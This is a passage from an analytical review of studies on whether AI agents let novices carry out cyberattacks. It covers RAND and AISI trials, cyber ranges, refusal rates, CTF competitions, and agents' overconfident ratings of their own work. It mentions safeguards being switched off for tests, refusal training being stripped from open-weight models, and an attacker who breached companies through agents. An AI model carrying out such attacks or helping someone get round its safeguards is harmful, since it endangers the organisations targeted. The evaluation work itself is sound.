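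These figures assume that errors are independent and that any error makes the task fail. Agents often do better than this on real tasks, since they may notice at step 12 that something went wrong at step 5. But they can also do worse, because a wrong belief at step 5 can spoil every later step that depends on it.

### Trying again only helps if success is visible

An agent can also run many times at little cost. If it completes a task 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5 = 83%. The novice gets that 83% only if they can tell which attempt worked. If all five look equally good, the novice has to pick one at random, and the chance of success is still 30%.

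In a capture-the-flag exercise, a novice can tell whether the agent succeeded by whether it found the hidden string. In the formula, φ is 1 and r is 0. The novice can run the agent again instead of attempting the task, so their lack of skill hardly matters. But nobody finds out whether a written plan for an experiment works until somebody carries it out.

The agent might judge its own attempts instead, but the evidence is not encouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was right.

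| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

The last column matters most for choosing between attempts, and a coin flip would score 50%. If an agent were overconfident by a constant amount, the novice could still submit the attempt the agent rated highest, but these agents could barely rank successes above failures.

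Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, cutting the share of failed solutions that got an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it got no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but those differences were not statistically significant.

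Suppose that, in the example with five attempts, the agent reviews each attempt and the novice submits one that got an estimate of at least 70%. With these figures, even if every correct attempt passes the review, the novice's chance of success is only about 37% with the ordinary review and 48% with the search for bugs, compared with 83% when success is visible. The true chances would be lower, since reviewers sometimes doubt good solutions.

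The agents might be better in use than they looked in the experiment, where the reviewers could read files but not run code because the researchers didn't want them to see the test results. When an agent can run good tests, some of its failures become visible. Newer models may also be better judges of their own work.

An agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it works, may contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used activations to predict whether agents would succeed at tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, and did so better than methods based on the models' output. They used small open models, and a novice using a commercial agent can't see its activations, but the company running the agent could use them to warn the novice.

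### Sending only the doubtful parts to a person

A compromise between checking everything and delegating everything is to have the AI do most of the work and a person handle the parts where the AI is unsure. Splitting the work at random cannot beat the better of those two approaches, because its result is a weighted average of theirs. The compromise works only if the person gets the parts that the AI would have got wrong.

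Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions from nine existing datasets. GPT-5-mini attempted each question 20 times, and its most common answer was used. About 420 members of the public answered the same questions, three to five per question. They had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. They could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the "people alone" scores are not entirely free of AI help.

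The test set had 952 questions after the researchers excluded one dataset that the AI had nearly mastered and reserved 40% of the remaining questions for calibration. The AI got 68.9% right, and people got 49.9% by majority vote. Sending questions to people according to the AI's and the people's confidence gave 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so we can't tell whether the gain was real.

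For the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues tried splitting up the work. GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks, about nine on average, answered them, and gave its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, which came to about 20% of them. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. Of the 122 such questions in the test set, 105 came from ordinary question-answering datasets:

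| Dataset | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Shared subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| All five | 105 | 32% | 30% | 34% |

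Across the five datasets, splitting the subtasks between people and the AI got 36 questions right, against 32 for the AI alone and 34 for people alone. The four-question lead over the AI is too small to mean much. The other 17 questions asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and the shared method got all of them wrong because its subtasks didn't ask about suspicion. With those questions included, it scored 29.5%, well below the AI's 37.7%.

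The researchers used the shared method only where confidence scores favoured it, and the AI's own answer everywhere else. This combination scored 69.2% across all 952 questions, 0.3 points above the AI alone. Partial delegation therefore did about as well as full delegation but took much more human effort.

People were most useful on the FACTS Search dataset, where they handled nearly half of the subtasks, often by looking up a single fact. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so the improvement over people alone came from the AI.

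Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary checking on the same 122 questions, by showing people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The advantage was small because two large effects nearly cancelled out. People ended up right on 24.6% of the questions the AI got wrong, which raised their accuracy by 15.3 points relative to the AI's, but wrong on 39.1% of the questions it got right, which lowered it by 14.7 points.

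These are the gain and loss from the extended formula, although the comparison is loose because people could also pick the AI's second suggestion. The gains from checking equaled the losses here, on questions chosen because the AI's confidence was low. With a stronger AI, people would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could change to wrong ones.

Without help, people also did worse on the questions the AI got wrong, answering 19.3% correctly, compared with 43.5% of those it got right. Huang and colleagues' formula uses the same p_w for both groups of questions, so it overstates how often a person can correct an AI's mistake. Across all questions, the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9%, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine points to the AI's score. The AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers for routing based on it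 to come close to that gain.

On some of the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of 0.90 or more, sent none of them to the person, and combined its answers into a wrong result.

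## Did agents solve the hacking tasks that novices with chatbots could not?

Hacking exercises should suit delegation better than most tasks, because finding a hidden string, called a flag, shows that the attempt succeeded. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, used the same hacking challenges in two studies published a month apart. It gave them to people working with or without a chatbot in one study, and to an agent in the other. Almost none of the people finished the harder challenges, but the agent solved every one.

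### The trial with people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on 157 participants who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND also sorted participants into skill tiers, including novices and a technical tier with some people who had a background in cybersecurity.

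The main challenges were three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects of AI access on completing a chain were not statistically significant.

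A result like that is compatible with quite a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 48% of 40 novices with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The uplift would be 18 percentage points, but the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 39. The difference between the novices' uplift and the technical participants' uplift is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates. RAND suggests that AI may help weaker participants more, but calls the evidence for this limited.

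Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than improving their performance on every step. Another possible reason is that people who got stuck early had little chance to show uplift on later questions.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. These figures cover only people who finished, so they could also understate the speedup. If AI helped some weaker participants finish instead of giving up, those participants probably took longer than the rest.

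### The same challenges with an agent

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried the challenges again with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than US$20. The trial's participants had eight hours.

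The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person stepped in only occasionally, when a process hung (stopped responding without ending).

We can't calculate the realised share from these results, because the formula needs the same AI in the assisted and model-alone scores, and the agent used newer models than the people did. On the hardest chains, people scored about 0% with or without AI and the agent scored 100%, so the formula would give a realised share of zero. But if the participants' models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, would have failed those chains alone, the participants did not underperform their AI on them.

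### Three things changed at once

Between the trial and the agent test, RAND changed the model, the interface and the operator.

AISI's own tests suggest that the newer models made a substantial difference. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). It estimates the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about 2.4-fold in the six months between August 2025, the date of the newest models in RAND's trial, and February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

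The interface can matter as much. Booz Allen, a US consultancy, ranked Claude Sonnet 5 at 15th of 18 models on attack skills, but the same model rivalled the leader once the firm added a scaffold, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The security company Irregular keeps its hardest tasks private so that models can't train on them. Models scored close to zero on these tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to a mixture of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Neither Irregular's results nor RAND's can separate these causes, which would take a test that varied one of them at a time.

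RAND's conclusion depends most on who operated the agents. Sperisen and colleagues write that people with no expertise can now solve all these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. But the operators seem to have been the researchers, since RAND's summary of the study mentions no recruited novices. The researchers had already run a trial on these challenges, so they knew what a solution looked like and roughly how long one should take. A novice might not know whether a program that was producing no output had hung or was still working.

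Still, the claim is plausible for these challenges, because the researchers contributed so little that a novice has few opportunities to do worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps: installing the tool, stating the goal well enough, and dealing with any hung process. With an agent that always succeeds, the novice would finish about 73% of the time (0.9 cubed), whereas novices in the trial almost never finished the harder chains. The chances could be much lower for people who have never opened a command line. RAND acknowledges that installing Claude Code may daunt some people but points out that a chatbot can help.

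The two studies show that an agent can solve these challenges without expert prompting. They also show that RAND's trial, which ended in January 2026, was already a poor guide to what the AI available that spring could do. We can still only predict how much of the agent's ability novices would put to use.

### What happened when real novices tried

There is little direct evidence on novices using hacking agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used the security agent CAI to try to approach the benchmark scores from a national cybersecurity competition. The agent made it easier to start by providing an overview, structure and guidance, which resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. The study also raised concerns about trust and dependency. Because it had only one student and no comparison group,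 we can't tell how much the agent raised the score.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* has more participants but does not test delegation. Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. They still had to use the code themselves, so the study is closer to RAND's trial than to RAND's agent test. In a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, agents helped experienced teams but produced weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

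A real attack fits RAND's claim better. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes over 1,000 recovered sessions in which an apparently inexperienced attacker left most of the technical work to agents. The attacker's own mistakes exposed the case. It shows that such attacks can succeed, but not how often, because nobody has counted the novices who tried and failed.

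Anthropic studied a larger group of attackers, 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted* reports that the least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. AI has apparently narrowed the difference in the range of techniques attackers try. But Anthropic found a clearer difference in their scaffolds. Higher-risk attackers build systems that link the stages of an attack and run with little human input.

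Risk did not correlate with whether an attacker used Claude Code, a chat interface or direct access to the model. This is some evidence against the idea that having an agent is enough. But the data mostly predate Opus 4.6 and cover only the attackers Anthropic caught.

### Targets that did not fight back

RAND's challenges were easier than real attacks in ways that favour the agent. Nobody was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future tests include active defenders.

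Having a flag to find also helped the agents. Irregular's agents solved nine of ten web security challenges, and its *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* points out that a clear test of success pushes an agent to continue after partial progress. Real security testing has many degrees of success, and Irregular expects noisier results without such a signal. A novice using an agent on a real system would have no flag either, and would again have to judge the agent's answers.

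One of RAND's agents also saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND presents this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It is also a measurement flaw, because the later model's time and cost leave out the earlier model's work. Resetting every target between attempts would fix this.

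RAND's wider claim, that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", has less support than its claim about the challenges. A real attacker has to find a suitable target, recognise success and avoid attention, and the agent test measured none of these.

### Longer attacks by agents working alone

AISI's simulations, called cyber ranges, are a better guide to what agents can do against whole networks. Each simulates a set of connected computers with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

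AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, includes results for Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's agent test. Opus 4.6 could finish everything RAND had asked of human beginners, but it averaged only 16 of the 32 steps in AISI's longer attack and never completed it. A full run cost about $85, more than four times the total for all of RAND's challenges. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and the success rate rose again within weeks.

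| Range | Model | Runs solved | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial site) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
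| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The newer Mythos Preview's 60% success rate on The Last Ones gives it a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only if a failed attempt has no consequences. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agents started with access to the network and faced no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the owner and make the next one less likely to succeed.

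Zero Energy is a harder test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. An infrastructure fault cut one GPT-6 Astra run short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

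A set-up error made the range easier than AISI intended by giving the agents more initial access to internal systems, although they still had no login details. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence body, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

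All of these scores come from models working alone. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although it said that a person steering the agent could improve the results. An expert probably would, but a novice who interrupted a 15-hour run to redirect the agent could easily make them worse.

### Refusals

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, which ordinary users can't do. Refusals were already an obstacle in RAND's trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and about 16 people, a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

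RAND says that refusals made participants less efficient. Refusals probably don't explain most of the failures on the hard chains, since the half of participants who were never refused rarely finished those chains either. Some of that half, though, may have avoided refusals only because they got stuck before they had anything sensitive to ask.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* found that the ten models it tested rarely refused in step-by-step conversations. This may be consistent with RAND's result, because RAND counted people who got a refusal, and each person might send dozens of messages in a day. If a model refused 1% of requests at random, about half of the people who sent 70 requests would get at least one refusal.

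Refusals could hurt a novice more when the agent does the whole task. Someone using a chatbot can sometimes do the refused part by hand, but a novice who has delegated everything probably can't. If an agent had a 2% chance of refusing at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and any refusal ended the run, it would finish only 52% of the time (0.98^32) even if it made no mistakes. This assumes that refusals are independent, which is unlikely, since a model that accepts the goal at the start may accept most later steps.

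Providers have tightened their controls since RAND's agent test. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, by late October 2026 every US developer whose leading models it tested was restricting autonomous attacks, through refusals, screening of requests or special authorisation. RAND's simple prompts might therefore fail on today's public models. Models that refuse to carry out attacks may still be able to find weaknesses in software, according to Booz Allen. An expert could use that help, but a novice, like the trial's participants, would not know how to turn it into a working attack.

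Anyone can download and run open-weight models without a provider's permission, and users can remove much of the training that makes them refuse. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as good as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. RAND's chains fall somewhere between the two kinds of test, so GLM-5.2 could probably solve at least some of them. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for much of 2025.

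The lag may grow, because closed models improved sharply after February 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model that outperformed GLM-5.2. On a benchmark of writing attack code, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of result in none of 41 samples, while the most capable models averaged 20.

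## Do novices delegate well when they have the choice?

In RAND's agent test, researchers handed the tasks to the agents, so the test doesn't show whether novices would do the same, or how well. The best evidence comes from a student hacking competition. Its organisers logged what players asked an AI to do, then ran agents built on the same AI models on the same challenges.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 24-hour event, which researchers from William & Mary and IBM ran on campus. The 17 challenges were new, so no solutions were online and no model had seen them in training. They were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each, for a total of 7,700.

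Of the 95 people who took part, 41 joined the study, mostly undergraduates in computing subjects. The researchers classed 22 of them as having zero or novice expertise, based on their self-rated hacking knowledge, and 17 had never entered a CTF before.

Each participant got an account on CTFriend, a chat assistant offering three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). It could search a library of security documents, but the players ran the commands it suggested and submitted the flags themselves. It was therefore a chatbot in practice, although the paper often calls it an agent. The researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 people.

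### Players handed over more than they had planned

Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. More than 60% expected to refine solutions with it, and a similar share expected to ask it to confirm their own ideas. In the logs, however, they most often delegated, typically by pasting in the full challenge description with a short instruction such as "solve this". Delegation made up about 38% of a typical participant's interactions, compared with an average of 16% for refining solutions, asking for confirmation and rejecting suggestions.

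Most participants had also said they would want to understand the AI's code or commands before running them. But the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the player pasting back the output was 23 seconds, and players rejected a suggestion after reviewing it less than 1% of the time. The challenge author read some of the logs and thought these players were just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

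In the biology study, assisted novices probably lost points by rejecting right answers. Here people rejected almost nothing, so their losses must have come mainly from what they told the AI and what they did when it got stuck.

The paper's abstract says that teams delegated larger pieces of work as the competition went on, but its appendix shows that this was true only of lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience. One of these players might begin by asking which command would produce a particular output and later ask, "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams often gave the AI whole challenges at the start, then split the remaining ones into smaller subtasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that these teams were collecting easy points from the challenges the AI could do alone and saving their own effort for the rest.

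Delegating more on hard challenges isn't necessarily a mistake for novices, who have little chance of solving them by hand. But the novices in the study delegated to a chatbot, so they still had to supply the files, run its commands and decide when to start again.

### Weak prompts and repeated requests

The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. People with more expertise used recognised prompting techniques more often (66% against 23%) and succeeded on more of the tasks they set the assistant (62% against 27%). The success rates exclude the roughly one third of finished tasks whose outcome the researchers could not determine.

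Less experienced participants also got more errors from the same models, in 42% of cases against 17%, and received 91% of the refusals. One player, for example, asked for a named target's social security number without giving the AI any context, and the model declined. Participants often blamed the AI for such refusals, but Tang and colleagues point out that the autonomous agents did not have the same trouble. Some of the model's apparent limits were probably due to how people asked.

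On harder challenges, players with little hacking knowledge often gave the AI too little information at the start and then spent many messages improving an approach that could not work. Some simply asked it to "give the flag". Some people with little AI experience also used a single conversation for several challenges over most of the competition, although the researchers had told them not to.

The weakest teams often delegated a challenge, failed, and delegated it again with no new information. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine. In these teams, 23% of full delegations came right before another attempt at the same challenge.

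Retrying often works in a CTF, but these players retried in the same conversation, so the model's earlier failures influenced each new attempt. The players also didn't ask for a different approach.

The evidence that repeated asking failed is uncertain because the paper defines a key figure inconsistently. The main text reports that 13% of these repeated requests succeeded, and uses this as evidence that they gave players no advantage. The appendix defines the same figure as the share of repeated requests that occurred alongside a failure, which would make 13% a failure rate. The claim that repeated asking was less successful than ordinary use depends on this figure, but the description of the behaviour does not.

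One trained person labelled every message, so all of these figures depend on that person's judgement. The same person relabelled 50 conversations three weeks later with 74% agreement, so the labels were fairly consistent, but a second reader might have classified the same behaviour differently.

### The novices who did well

Some people with no hacking knowledge solved challenges. User 21 reported no experience in any category of hacking, and the logs supported this. User 21 asked the assistant for explanations rather than solutions, then used the explanations to set it new tasks. This player solved several challenges and came second among the participants with no experience. User 21 said afterwards that the biggest difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

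Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in other beginners who asked a lot of questions and persisted after failures. These players may have done better because of how they used the AI, or they may have been more motivated or quicker learners who would have done better anyway. The study did not assign players to different ways of working, so we can't separate these explanations.

AI expertise seemed to make up for some missing hacking knowledge, though people with high expertise in both did best. Among people with low hacking expertise and high AI expertise, 64% got intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Of those with low expertise in both, 85% solved one challenge or none.

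However, high AI expertise in this study meant having solved more than five security challenges with AI. These participants had practised almost exactly the task the study tested, so the result gives little evidence about someone who mostly uses a chatbot to write emails.

The group sizes are also hard to reconcile. The percentages 64% and 91% fit 7 and 10 people out of 11. But 22 participants had low AI expertise, and only three of them had more than novice hacking knowledge, which leaves 19 people with little of either. The number with little hacking knowledge was also 22, so only three of those could have had high AI expertise. The researchers may have used a different cut-off for this comparison, but the result rests on very few people either way.

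### The same models, working alone

The researchers also tested four scaffolds with the same three models, for 12 combinations. Two of the scaffolds, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent, were specialised tools for CTF challenges. The other two were Claude Code and a proprietary security agent, which its developers ran. Each combination got up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit of $1 to $20 per attempt. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

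| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, which would have placed second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, which would have placed third. The higher-scoring combination cost $96.32 in model fees, though the paper also gives the figure as $95.32. It missed five challenges, each of which at most one human team solved.

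Tang and colleagues say the agent needed about four hours, around a fifth of the time the human teams had. But the average times they report for each type of challenge add up to nearly 15 hours. The four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved.

The solve rates for each challenge imply that the average human team solved about 4.3 of the 17. This is far fewer than the best agents solved, but more than the Cybench agent solved with any of the models. Whether the teams underperformed the AI therefore depends on which scaffold the AI uses when it works without humans. Sonnet 4.5 without humans solved between 3 and 12 challenges, depending on the scaffold.

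The two best scaffolds let the model type commands straight into a terminal and install any tools it needed, so it could often fix problems itself. The other two made the model work through custom commands or a fixed set of tools. The NYU agent, for example, failed both web challenges with every model, largely because its network tool could not hold an interactive session. Its designers built it for hacking challenges but had not anticipated what these ones would require. The proprietary agent's developers also told it to plan over the long term. They suspect that models are better with ordinary tools because they saw many examples of them in training.

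A good scaffold helped much less with a weak model. Replacing the Cybench agent with the proprietary one raised the score from 3 to 12 with Sonnet 4.5, but only from 1 to 3 with Haiku 3.5. A scaffold can run commands and return the results, but the model has to choose the commands and interpret the results. Agents using Haiku 3.5 often reread the challenge and started over, losing their earlier progress.

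Tang and colleagues conclude that the model determines how well an agent can perform at best. The table supports this, but it also shows that a bad scaffold can limit performance, because upgrading the Cybench agent from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 raised its score only from 1 to 3. Some of the difference between scaffolds may also come from hardware, since the proprietary agent ran on a 64-core server and the Cybench agent ran on an eight-core Mac.

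### Why handing over worked for agents and not for novices

The paper's explanation is that agents avoid the human bottleneck by writing their own prompts and choosing their own tools. But the agents did not always start with better instructions than the novices'. The developers of the proprietary agent said they gave it the description and files and simply told it to "solve the challenge", which is almost exactly what the novices were typing into CTFriend.

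The big difference came after the first message. The agent could keep working until its budget ran out, while a novice had to carry each result back to the chatbot. The researchers' reading of a few logs fits this explanation. When players only copied the challenge description into the assistant, it did at best about as well as the autonomous agents, but it sometimes did better when they added useful knowledge of their own. On one hardware challenge, a team that added such knowledge solved the whole first part and got further than any of the agents whose logs the researchers had studied.

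Unlike RAND's two studies, this comparison used the same models for the people and the agents, so a newer model can't explain the agents' lead. It still isn't a clean test of delegation:

- The people worked in teams under a 24-hour limit, while each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge.
- The researchers tried six versions of the prompt for Claude Code and reported the best one. A novice would not know in advance which was best.
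- More than half of the people in the competition were outside the study, so the human scoreboard does not show how well people did with CTFriend in particular.
- The study had no group without AI, so we can't calculate uplift or the realised share.

Most importantly, no novice operated an agent. If a beginner had opened Claude Code and pasted in the description and files, they might have scored close to 4,600 points. They might also have stopped it too early, or accepted a decoy flag. (One of the researchers' prompts warned the agent to beware of pitfalls, and another told it not to give up too early.)

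Skilled people could improve on the agent's results. The developers of the proprietary agent later solved two of the five challenges it had missed by watching it work and occasionally stepping in, which raised its score to 5,700, above every human team. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a graphical display. A person with experience of reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its compiled code) told it to analyse the code instead. That took only a few messages, but a novice would probably not have known that the agent was wasting its time.

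### NeuroGrid

A much larger contest, NeuroGrid, allowed agents from the start. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held it over three days in November 2025, with separate competitions for AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams linked their agents to the contest platform, usually with people supervising.

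Overall, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the other teams' rate. The ratio was 2.84 among the top quarter of each group, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top 5%. This pattern suggests that weaker teams benefited most from AI, but IT Brief New Zealand reported that weaker teams had worse outcomes, which suggests they benefited least.

Lower-ranked teams solved more challenges with AI, but Hack The Box reported in its press release that the lower-performing AI teams were also 12.5% slower, because their agents often got stuck in loops. Being slower does not necessarily mean they did worse, because the company measured speed only among teams that solved a given challenge. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weak team without AI solves a challenge only if someone already knows the method, and may take an hour to do so. With an agent, other weak teams might also solve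 it, but after five hours of failed attempts. The AI teams would then solve more challenges but be slower on average.

A smaller ratio for the best teams does not prove that agents did less for them. If AI raised the share of challenges solved from 5% to 16% for weak teams and from 50% to 84.5% for strong teams, the ratios would be 3.2 and 1.69, but the strong teams would have gained about three times as many percentage points.

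Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averaging the results. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any human-only team solved. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 40% of the time against 20% for human-only teams, and another 5% of the time against 1%, the average ratio would be 3.5, even though the AI teams' overall solve rate was only 2.1 times as high.

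We can estimate a simpler ratio from the published figures. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, as did 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Judging by the report's cover, these successful teams solved 27% and 16% of the challenges, respectively. Including the teams that solved nothing, the rates are about 20% for all active AI teams and 7% for all active human-only teams, a ratio of about 2.7. The press release describes 27% and 16% as the rates for top teams, but that seems less likely because the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

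Neither ratio measures how much an agent would help a novice. Teams chose which competition to enter, and the AI competition mainly attracted people who already had an agent or could set one up. The human-only teams may have included many more casual entrants, some of whom tried one challenge and left, which could produce a large ratio even if the agents added little. "Lower-ranked" refers to a team's final position, not its members' training, so a low-ranked AI team might have had skilled members and a badly configured agent.

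Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the results too, because it sells cybersecurity training and its report advises companies to spend more on training staff to direct and check AI. The warning that AI gives beginners a "productivity illusion", in which they complete more work without understanding it, may be right, but the contest did not measure what anyone learned.

0ca (2025) reports in *Neurogrid CTF* coming fifth in the AI competition with 38 of 45 flags, without solving any challenge by hand. 0ca's supervision consisted of launching the agents, watching for them to stop, and prompting them to try something new when they stopped without solving the challenge. A novice could probably learn to do that, but 0ca also had a system called BoxPwnr to run the agents and knew when a fresh start was worthwhile.

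### Who brings an agent?

Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams let teams choose whether to register agent accounts alongside their human members. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams registered 93 of these accounts, but only 46 accounts were active. They appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) and 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%).

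The stronger teams were more likely to have agents, but the company notes that this does not prove the agents made them stronger. Good teams may adopt new tools sooner. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts and scored 4.6% of the points. The rest of the points came from accounts registered to people, who could have been using AI themselves, so the 4.6% may understate the agents' contribution.

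The rules also affected these numbers. Hack The Box said that it wanted to reward "human expertise augmented with AI, not unattended AI execution", and warned that obvious over-automation could cost a team its prize. A novice team that let an agent do everything would have gone against the spirit of the contest. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the teams that might have needed help mostly did not bring an agent. This could mean that weaker teams don't think to delegate or can't set up an agent, but some may have been following the rules.

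### One novice with an agent

The closest evidence on a novice who did use an agent is Schachner's case study of herself at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. She had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems, but none in hacking. After practising on easier challenges with an agent called CAI, she used it to attempt five from a national competition. She and her co-author compared her results with a survey of 29 people, most with some hacking experience, who had tried challenges from the competition.

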